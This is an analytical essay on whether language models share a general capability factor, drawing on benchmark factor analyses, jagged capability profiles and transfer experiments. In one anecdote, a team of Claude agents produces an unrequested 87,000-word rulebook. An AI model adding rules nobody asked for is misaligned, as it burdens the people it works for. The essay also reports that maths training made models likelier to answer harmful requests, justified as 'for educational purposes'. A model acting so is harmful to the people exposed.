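Zhu had decided in advance that a fall of at least 15 points would count as a pass, so the test failed by a tenth of a point. This near miss means very little. When Zhu repeatedly resampled the 96 configurations, the 95 percent interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. Zhu also acknowledges that the 15-point threshold came from a misreading of Kearns's thesis, which Zhu had taken to show that correcting for size lowered the dominant factor's share from 72 to 41 percent.

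The result also depends on what counts as one test-taker. Zhu originally planned to use one row for each underlying model, and 89 models had complete scores. Among these, the first factor's share started at 90.2 percent and fell by 24.1 points. In a separate subset of 58 models with known training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), adjusting for date lowered the share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3 points.

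| Analysis | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns, 4,395 models | Size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Kearns, 4,395 models | Size | First eigenvalue, out of 19 | 11.70 | 9.34 |
| Zhu, 96 configurations | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu, 89 separate models | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 90.2% | 66.1% |

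After the date adjustment, parallel analysis still kept one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one. But two other benchmarks, one on knowledge and one on difficult computer tasks, also loaded heavily on that factor, and it correlated at 0.67 with one of the other two. On this evidence, a model's ability to do office work is largely the same dimension as its ability to pass exams, with perhaps a small separate component.

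### Whether one number predicts the rest

Testing the prediction claim requires benchmarks left out of the calculation, so Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and compared two ways of predicting its scores. One used a plain average of the other 11 benchmarks, and the other used three factors estimated from them. For each hidden benchmark, Zhu divided the 96 configurations into five groups, set one aside, used the other four to learn how to predict the hidden scores, and checked the predictions on the group set aside.

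| Used to predict an economic benchmark | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and size | 46% |
| Average of the other 11 benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other 11 benchmarks | 81% |

The average predicted very well, and the three factors predicted slightly better. The factors reduced squared error by 0.037 (95 percent interval 0.019 to 0.055), about a sixth of the average's error. They also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the structure that a single number doesn't capture isn't specific to economic work.

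These gains came from linear methods, which predict a score from a weighted sum of the inputs. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which predict a score by sorting models into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions. With those methods, using the three factors instead of the average increased the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. The linear result is more credible because the tree methods made larger errors than the best linear method even when they used only the average, and 96 configurations are a small sample for learning such rules. Still, the benefit of using three factors is small and depends on the method.

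Parallel analysis found one factor, which is consistent with three factors predicting better. With 96 configurations, a second component needed about 13 percent of the total variance to count as more than chance, and it had about 8 percent. A dimension that small can still improve predictions a little. The parallel analysis result is therefore weaker evidence for a single dimension than it sounds.

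Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found further evidence for a second dimension. They collected published scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, with more than three-quarters of the table blank. They hid some of the known scores and tried to predict them from the rest. The predictions were best when each model was described by two numbers, and their final method had a median error of 4.6 points. They also tested it on 27 models using only data from before each model's release. Given five scores for a new model, it predicted the others with a median error of 4.8 points.

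That result makes it less likely that the correlations are a quirk of one set of models. It doesn't rule out tuning to well-known benchmarks. Many of the scores also came from the models' developers, and the table mixed different test conditions.

Hardy and colleagues analyzed answers to individual questions instead of total scores. They measured how well different factor models distinguished right answers from wrong ones in data held back from the analysis, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single general factor scored 0.90, and adding a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks raised this to 0.95. But a factor model with only the six benchmark factors also scored 0.95, probably because a language model's other answers on the same benchmark already predict the remaining ones very well. The general factor is more useful for predicting how a language model will do on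 a benchmark it has not been tested on.

Tasks unlike the usual benchmarks provide a harder test of whether one factor dominates. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: matrix puzzles, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. For ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97, but it is clearly positive. However, scores on the picture version of the matrix puzzles correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. A high average on the standard benchmarks, most of which use text, therefore did not predict whether a model could solve a visual puzzle.

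### How much of the hypothesis this supports

The evidence supports the correlation claim well. Scores on different benchmarks correlate positively in every large sample of language models described here, and most of the correlation remains after adjusting for model size. The strict reading, that every pair of tasks correlates positively, might still be false among models of the same size, because the correlations for some of Kearns's 171 task pairs became slightly negative after the adjustment. With thousands of models, even a small negative correlation may not be due to chance.

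The prediction claim is also largely true, at least for the kinds of benchmark developers commonly report. By a rough calculation from Zhu's figures, the average accounts for at least (77 − 46)/(100 − 46), or 57 percent, of the variation that date and size leave unexplained. One number is therefore useful even for comparing models of similar age. But this was a fairly easy test, because when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained in the average. Hiding all four at once would better test whether exam results predict performance at work.

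None of this is evidence for the strong version over its rivals. In the earlier example, developers put different amounts of effort into everything, and this produced figures close to the real ones without any general capacity. Zhu makes the same point about the benchmark correlations, which fit either one underlying capability or several that improve together over time.

Adjusting for model size and age can't settle the matter either. If larger networks have more of some general capacity, adjusting for size removes part of that capacity's effect as well as any coincidental correlation, so the strong version could still be true even if the correlations fell sharply. The remaining correlation is just as ambiguous, because models of the same size and age can still differ in their developers' data and budgets.

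Kearns acknowledges that the structured capabilities model cannot establish causes, because it only describes differences between existing language models. To test for causes, Kearns suggests changing the circuits linked to a capability inside a language model and measuring the effect on performance.

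## What a single score leaves out

In Zhu's test, the average of 11 benchmarks left almost a quarter of the variance in economic benchmarks unexplained. Some of that remainder is random error, but some may come from real differences in what models are good at. There may also be weaknesses that every model shares, which correlations between models can't reveal.

### The "Claudiness" component

Epoch AI looked for differences between models in the scores behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. Many scores were missing, so it used only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. To estimate each remaining missing score, it took the five models with the most similar scores on other benchmarks and averaged their results on the missing one, giving closer matches more weight.

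Filling in a model's missing scores from its nearest neighbours can itself add correlations. The nearest neighbours of a Claude model are likely to be other Claude models, so the filled-in scores may make the family look more uniform than it is.

The first component's weights were all positive and fairly even, with the largest ranging from 0.19 to 0.30. It accounted for about half of the variance, but benchmarks that correlate at around 0.7, as Epoch AI's typically do, should give a first component that accounts for about 70 percent. The exclusion of older benchmarks and errors in the filled-in scores may each explain part of the gap.

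A second component was on the borderline of what random data could produce. These benchmarks had the largest weights on it:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
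| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Visual reasoning about physics | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Extremely hard mathematics | −0.26 |

The analyst first described a high score on this component as being good at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions by itself, and bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on the component all came from Anthropic, and the five that scored lowest all came from OpenAI.

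A high score on the second component means that a model is worse at mathematics than its general level would predict, so the negative weights do not mean that Claude models are bad at mathematics. The method requires the second component to be uncorrelated with the first, and since the first has only positive weights, the second must have both positive and negative weights.

Anthropic's models did not excel at advanced mathematics without a focused investment in it, which Epoch AI's author counts as slight evidence for the contingent world. "Slight" seems right. The top five include models from both 2024 and 2025, which a lasting company priority explains more easily than noise does, but such a priority is also compatible with a general capacity.

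### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer claims that the general factor in language models peaked around the start of 2024 and has weakened since. His full table covers 14 benchmarks, with 42 percent of the cells filled. On the five core benchmarks, adjusting for date reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 percent, and all ten pairwise correlations remained positive.

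He then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Period | Models | First component's share | Share at the 95th percentile of shuffled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | Not calculated |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 64% |
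| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% | Not possible |

He argues that all abilities rose together in the second period because every company took the same approach of training larger models on more data. Companies then began to specialise. Some companies trained models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, to reason at length before answering, which helped more with hard mathematics and science than with recalling facts.

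The fall to 64 percent can't support this explanation, because it comes from only four models. With four models, the squared correlation between two unrelated benchmarks averages 1/3. By a rough calculation, the first component of four unrelated benchmarks would then explain about 60 percent of the variance. So four models are too few to show whether a general factor is strong, weak or absent.

The second eigenvalue Krakauer gives for this period, 1.88, is also inconsistent with the first component's 64 percent share of the variance. That share corresponds to an eigenvalue of 2.56, and the two add up to 4.44, more than the total variance of 4. The second eigenvalues in his table all seem to be too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models, which can happen when software mixes two formulas for the variance. With four models, the corrected value is 1.88 × 3/4 = 1.41. Four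 models can yield at most three components with any variance, so the three eigenvalues must average 4/3, or about 1.33, and a second eigenvalue of 1.41 is unremarkable. Krakauer calls the two-factor pattern descriptive and says he can't confirm it statistically.

The top scores were also nearing the benchmarks' ceilings. He estimates that the best MMLU scores level off at about 94 percent, and near that ceiling correlations fall even if the general factor has not weakened.

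In a better comparison, which uses all five core benchmarks and seven models from each of the two middle periods, the first component's share fell from 92 to 77 percent. Krakauer argues that progress over time can't explain this, since the models in each period came out within months of one another. But a wider range of models produces stronger correlations, and the earlier period lasted 13 months while the later one lasted only six, at a time when scores on MATH were rising by 34 points a year.

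Chance is another possible explanation. Shares of 92 and 77 percent correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. For a single pair of benchmarks, two groups of seven models would differ by that much about 40 percent of the time if nothing had changed. Averaging over ten pairs reduces the uncertainty only slightly, because every pair uses the same seven models.

When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share on the four benchmarks peaked at 95.5 percent and ended at 93.3 percent. He also reports a "great rotation" on the five-benchmark set, in which the component's weights turned by 6.4 degrees when he added DeepSeek V3. The cosine of that angle is 0.994, where 1 would mean no change, so the general score was nearly the same before and after.

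His idea that companies have specialised is plausible, and Epoch AI's second component fits it. But his data do not establish that the general factor has fallen.

### Trade-offs that arithmetic creates

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which a gain in one ability comes with a loss in another. He removed the first component from the five core benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24.

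Removing the component would have produced an average close to this for any set of models. Suppose there are K tests, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, all with the same weight on the first component.

1. Removing the component leaves each test's difference from the model's average over all K tests.
2. For every model, these differences add up to zero, so the variance of their sum is also zero.
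3. If each difference has variance v and each pair has covariance c, the variance of the sum is Kv + K(K − 1)c.
4. Setting this to zero gives a correlation of c/v = −1/(K − 1).

For five tests the result is −0.25, however strongly the original scores correlate. Krakauer's weights are almost equal, from 0.44 to 0.46, so we would expect an average of −0.24 even if all five benchmarks measured a single capacity plus random error.

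Individual pairs are more informative, because some of their correlations are far from −0.25. After he removed the component, GSM8K and HumanEval correlated at 0.53, MATH and GPQA Diamond (a test of graduate-level science) at 0.59, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at −0.80. These differences from −0.25 are probably too large to be due to chance, which supports his split between execution and reasoning benchmarks.

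Adjusting for date is a fairer way to look for trade-offs because it does not force any correlation to be negative. After this adjustment, GSM8K correlated at 0.90 with HumanEval and at 0.47 with GPQA Diamond. Models that were ahead of their time in school arithmetic were usually ahead in graduate science too, though less reliably than in coding. The benchmarks seem to form groups, but there is no sign that progress in one group hinders progress in the other.

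### Why studies count different numbers of factors

Haznitrama and colleagues found one factor in language-model scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three, interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. The studies used different models and tasks, but much of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding how many factors to keep.

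Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks and used two rules to choose the number of factors: keep those with an eigenvalue above 1, and keep enough to account for 85 percent of the variance. The first rule is lenient for a table of this size. Even if all 44 tasks were unrelated, about 18 components would have eigenvalues above 1 by chance, and the largest would be above 3. The second rule doesn't account for chance. Suppose one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance in ten benchmarks, as Haznitrama and colleagues found, and the rest is spread evenly over nine other factors. Reaching 85 percent would take five factors, though parallel analysis might find only one.

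Parallel analysis can also miss real factors. On Krakauer's five benchmarks, the first eigenvalue was 4.50, which left only 0.50 for all the other components. The second component needed an eigenvalue of 1.48 to pass, so the test could not have detected a second factor even if one existed.

The three-factor result is the weakest. It is based on 29 models, and Kearns points out that it fits the scores badly. It reached 0.70 on a common index of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.90. Most of the tasks in its language-modelling factor measured how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with results in the same unit, so the factor may partly reflect a shared way of scoring.

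Even when analysts agree on the number of factors, they can disagree about what the factors are. Take the earlier example of two verbal and two spatial tests, with correlations of 0.8 within each pair and 0.2 between the pairs. Three descriptions fit these correlations equally well:

- A general factor, on which every test loads at 0.71, and a contrast between verbal and spatial tests.
- A verbal and a spatial ability that correlate with each other at 0.25.
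- Two uncorrelated skills, where each test loads at 0.89 on one and 0.11 on the other.

The general factor is obvious in the first description but almost invisible in the last. Maimon and colleagues require their skills to be uncorrelated, so finding eight of them does not rule out a strong general factor. They do not claim that eight is the only correct number. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, helped name the skills, but the names did not affect the calculations.

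In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) decide in advance which skills the benchmarks measure. For each skill, they pick "anchor" benchmarks that they assume measure only that skill. They treat each model's level on a skill as a starting point shared by its family, such as Llama 3, plus the effects of its size and training data. They report that separate patterns for each skill describe the scores of hundreds of models better than one overall law. The anchors make the skills easy to interpret, but researchers choose them based on earlier studies or their own knowledge of the field, so the results can't show that models really have those skills.

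For the weak version, extra factors matter only as far as they improve predictions, and in Zhu's test they did so only slightly.

### Profiles that are jagged by human standards

A system has a jagged profile if it is far better at some tasks than at others that people find about equally hard. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score a system on ten abilities, each worth 10 points, drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence that places broad abilities beneath g.

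| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Few healthy adults would have such a profile. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be like a person with amnesia. Developers can also use a strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model that can't remember last week's work can reread the full record if it fits in working memory. This takes a lot of computation, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt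 that it could replace long-term memory on projects that last weeks.

How serious a gap looks depends on the method of averaging. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* replaces the ordinary average of n ability scores s with

((1/n) Σ sᵖ)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The paper averages the results for all p between −1 and 1, which cuts GPT-5 from 58 percent (a point more than the total above) to 24 percent and GPT-4 from 27 to 7. The exact numbers mean little, because a single zero makes the result zero whenever p is 0 or less. The paper therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's score depends partly on how tiny that number is. But the drop still shows how much an ordinary average depends on letting strengths make up for weaknesses.

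Newer models have since replaced both of these systems. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there.

He tried very different tasks. He asked the model to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, for which he knew of no public instructions. The model read the keyboard's control software and wrote six games that worked on the first attempt. It also screened 22 business ideas and developed one into a plan that would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had produced it.

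It did worse when Mollick asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game in which the reader had to ring bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but found none of them on its own. *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a similar failure of judgement. Mollick had a team of the model's agents building 3D worlds, and after two days he told them to stop making new ones and polish those they had. Within days they had built a bureaucracy with an 87,000-word rulebook.

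These are one person's impressions of tasks he chose and mostly judged himself, but they suggest that the gaps have changed. Mollick says that the gaps used to be simple errors or hallucinations and are now lapses in taste and judgement, which are harder to describe and which few benchmarks measure.

### Separating generality from capability

Two systems can have the same average score when one handles every easy task and the other succeeds at scattered tasks of all difficulties. In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed separate measures of capability and generality to tell such systems apart. Let h be the difficulty of a task and ψ(h) the share of tasks of that difficulty that a system solves. Then

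capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh,

spread S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²),

and generality is 1/S. Capability measures how far up the scale of difficulty a system gets. Spread is zero if the system solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it, and it grows when the system fails easy tasks while solving hard ones.

Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and that a system solves half of the tasks at every level. Its capability is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The integral of hψ(h) is 0.5 × 50 = 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and the generality is 0.2. Here it is beside three other imaginary systems:

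| Tasks solved | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| All up to difficulty 2, none above | 2 | 0 | Infinite |
| 80 percent at every level | 8 | 4 | 0.25 |

The last system is the most capable, but it is less general than the one that solves only the easiest tasks. A person who relies on the last system can't be sure that it will get an easy task right.

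Unlike a general factor, this kind of generality belongs to a single system and needs no comparison with others. It also doesn't depend on what is inside the system, so a collection of specialists that covered the easy tasks in every field would have perfect generality. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers should evaluate breadth directly and stop assuming a hidden trait called intelligence. The paper is right that measuring breadth doesn't require the strong version, but this isn't evidence against the strong version, since a single capacity could still explain a system's breadth.

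The result also depends on whether task difficulty is based on human experience or on how often AI models fail. By human experience, a model that proves theorems but can't remember a conversation from yesterday has low generality. If difficulty is based on AI failure rates, remembering that conversation is one of the hardest tasks, and failing it barely lowers the model's generality.

### How jagged models can still correlate

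A jagged profile may seem to contradict the strong correlations between benchmarks, but the two are compatible. A correlation compares each score with the average of all models on the same benchmark. If every model is good at essays and bad at remembering, the difference between those two averages disappears from the calculation. Here are some invented scores for three models and a person:

| | Essays | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Memory for last week |
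|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Model B | 75 | 70 | 20 | 4 |
| Model C | 90 | 90 | 30 | 6 |
| Person | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Among the three models, every pair of tests correlates perfectly, and one component accounts for all the variance. Model C beats the person at essays and mathematics but is very bad at remembering last week. Adding the person to the sample lowers the correlation between essays and memory from 1 to 0.24. A general factor found among language models may therefore rank them well but be useless for deciding whether one of them has reached human level.

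GPT-5 beat GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues tested and tied on the other three. Its abilities mostly rose together, but its profile stayed jagged. Both models scored zero for storing memories, so a factor analysis could not use that ability because it has no variance. People who design benchmarks also have little reason to keep a test that every model fails completely. The general factor therefore summarises only abilities on which current models differ.

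Jagged profiles are compatible with the weak version but harder to reconcile with the strong one. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total score more than doubled, while the score for storing memories stayed at zero. This contradicts the strong version's claim, if taken literally, that raising a general capacity improves every task. A defender could answer that both models lacked any mechanism for storing new memories, and that better thinking can't replace a missing part, just as it can't make a blind person see. That answer is reasonable, but it means developers have to build some abilities separately, however capable the rest of the system becomes.

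## Whether training on one task improves others

The most direct way to test the strong version is to train a model further on a single subject and test it on other subjects before and after. This changes only one thing. OpenAI changed many things between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so comparing the two models' scores can't show which change improved which ability.

### What training on mathematics should do

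Suppose researchers train a model only on mathematics and its mathematics scores rise. If the training raised a general capacity, scores should also rise on every other task where better thinking helps, such as programming, science and planning. In Epoch AI's contingent world, only mathematics would improve. If skills consist of many small overlapping elements, as in Thomson's model, scores would rise on tasks that share many elements with mathematics and barely change on the rest. Scores on other tasks could also fall, because new training can overwrite what a model learned earlier. The weak version concerns only differences between models, so it implies nothing about how training changes a single model.

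A single capacity also predicts a pattern in the gains. If training on subject s raises the capacity by δ(s), and each unit of capacity adds λ(t) points to the score on an untrained task t, then

gain on task t = λ(t) × δ(s).

The ratio of the gains on two untrained tasks is then the same no matter what the model trained on, because δ(s) cancels. If training on chess raises programming scores twice as much as planning scores, training on chemistry should too. This can only hold roughly, because scores level off near 0 and 100 percent.

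If training improves performance only in mathematics, a defender of the strong version could still attribute the gain to techniques specific to mathematics. Worse performance on other tasks that require thought is harder to explain, unless the training also damaged something else.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone. They rewarded the model for correct final answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same model on 48,000 problems from the collection used in the first study. The table gives scores before and after training.

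| Benchmark | Huan and colleagues | Cheng, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 |
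| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 |
| HaluEval (avoiding false statements) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 |

The science and programming results are good evidence of transfer. Scores started at nearly the same level in both studies and rose in both, with larger gains in the study where mathematics improved more.

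The planning result is much weaker evidence. The same untrained model scored 10.7 in one study and 54.3 in the other, so most of the 55-point gain probably came from learning to answer in a form that the scoring program could read. Huan and colleagues' headline figure for transfer to the four other reasoning tasks is about 80 percent. They calculate it by dividing the average percentage improvement on those tasks by the average percentage improvement in mathematics. ACPBench, the planning test, supplies nearly nine-tenths of the improvement on the four tasks. Without it, the figure would be about 15 percent.

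Cheng, Huang and colleagues also tested abilities that the earlier study left out. The model got worse at using software tools (30.9 to 22.7) and at refusing harmful requests (74.0 to 66.3 on one test). Its scores rose on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and fell on six. Refusing a harmful request may have little to do with better thinking, but better thinking should help with using tools and following instructions.

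They gave the same mathematics training to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already completed post-training. Its scores rose on only four of the 14 benchmarks. On eight of them, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions. Gemma's tool use score improved from 43.3 to 52.6, for example, while its planning score fell. But Gemma also improved little in mathematics, gaining only 2.5 points on AIME 2024, so a defender of the strong version could say that its general capacity had hardly changed.

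Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model uses. In a simplified version of their theory, training keeps the strategies that worked best on similar training problems and drops the others. Suppose a model uses strategy A 20 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 50 percent, and mathematics training keeps A and B but drops C. The model then uses A in 0.2/0.5, or 40 percent, of its attempts. Its success rate doubles on a new task where only A works, but falls from 50 percent to zero on one where only C works.

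There is some evidence for this. On 240 questions with 16 answers each, training reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model had not used in its 16 attempts, although the original model might have used it if given more attempts. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and the trained model solved 25. On a task called BoxNet, however, training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent.

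If this explanation is right, training on mathematics can improve science scores without raising any capacity, because the model picks a useful strategy more often. A defender of the hypothesis might answer that choosing strategies well is the general capacity, but a model that had become better at choosing should not stop using strategies that work on other tasks.

### Learning by imitation

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. Huan and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on mathematics solutions written by a larger one. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 60.4 to 85.0, but its programming score fell from 29.7 to 21.9 and its instruction-following score from 69.2 to 42.3. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports a similar contrast for models trained on visual games and tested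 on mathematics, where reinforcement learning raised scores by 12.3 percent and fine-tuning lowered them by 1.9 percent.

In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 63.0 on AIME 2024, almost twice the score of the one trained by reinforcement learning, but it was worse at programming than it had been before fine-tuning. This is a problem for anyone who treats mathematics scores as a measure of general capacity.

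Some of the drops in score probably don't reflect a loss of ability. The same fine-tuned model scored zero on a benchmark called Science, but it can't have forgotten science, because its score on the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond rose from 42.4 to 56.1. The model had learned to reason at length, and it may have run out of space because the Science benchmark limited answers to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words).

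Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that other fine-tuning experiments may have stopped too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, programming and science had gained little and some other scores had fallen. After eight passes, most scores had recovered and risen above where they started. The researchers also varied what the model imitated:

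| Training data | AIME 2024 | Programming | Graduate science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, with full reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same mathematics, final summaries only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Countdown, with full reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

In the simple game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The game teaches almost nothing about science, but training on it improved science scores more than training on varied mathematics problems with the reasoning left out. The model probably learned a way of working that carried over, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach. On the science test, the untrained model already scored well above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so learning the answer format can explain less of this gain.

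This is some of the best evidence for broad transfer, but it has limits. The mathematics solutions came from a larger model with wide abilities, so the smaller one may have learned more than mathematics by imitating it. Weaker models gained less. Training on mathematics with full reasoning also made models more likely to answer harmful requests, sometimes after their reasoning described the request as "for educational purposes".

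*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons gave fine-tuning too little data. In the paper's experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average on 12 general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem, while ordinary fine-tuning used one correct solution. Fine-tuning on about 138,000 attempts, including wrong ones, worked as well as reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning on the best mixture of data worked better. But 90 percent of that mixture came from a model already trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can pass on gains from reinforcement learning, but not that it would have produced those gains on its own.

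The ten-point gain is also less general than it sounds, because three of the 12 tests account for about four-fifths of it. On one, MMLU-Pro, the score rose from 9.2 to 45.7. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so random guessing would have scored higher than the model did before training. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

### Reasoning habits that carry over

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained OLMo3-7B, a fully open model, on four kinds of logic puzzle and tested it on 100 very hard olympiad problems. The share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16 to 23 percent after it was trained to imitate puzzle solutions, and to 29 percent after reinforcement learning on puzzles. A version with an extra reward for unusual correct solutions reached 36 percent. Each increase is only six or seven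 problems, so chance could explain any one of them, but it is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

The researchers then used a classifier to label the steps in the model's mathematics solutions. After the model was trained to imitate puzzle solutions, the average number of checks per solution rose from 0.1 to 4.0. Reinforcement learning raised it to 5.6, but the model abandoned lines of reasoning 80 percent less often. The extra reward for unusual solutions restored some of this backtracking.

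Checking and backtracking help with many subjects, so a defender of the hypothesis could reasonably count them as parts of a general capacity. But one went up while the other went down, so they are at least two separate abilities. The model already knew a lot of mathematics from earlier training, and Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the puzzles taught it to search and check better, not that they taught it new mathematics.

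### Why some subjects gain more than others

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from a different subject, and tested each copy on all four subjects. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
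| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Every score improved, as the strong version predicts. Training on logic raised mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. But logic and puzzle scores each improved much more from training on that same task than from training on any other.

The ratios don't fit a single capacity well. Science training helped mathematics 5.7 times as much as it helped logic, while for puzzle training the ratio was only 1.4. With one run per subject, some of that difference may be noise. The answer format is again a problem. The science test has four options per question, but the untrained model scored only about 10 percent. After mathematics training it scored 19.6 percent, still below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the gain is not evidence that the model got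 better at science.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on six subjects. They continued each run until scores levelled off, so that the models had time to learn the format. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on other subjects. They improved much less at logic, questions about tables, and predicting what a program will do unless they were trained on those subjects directly.

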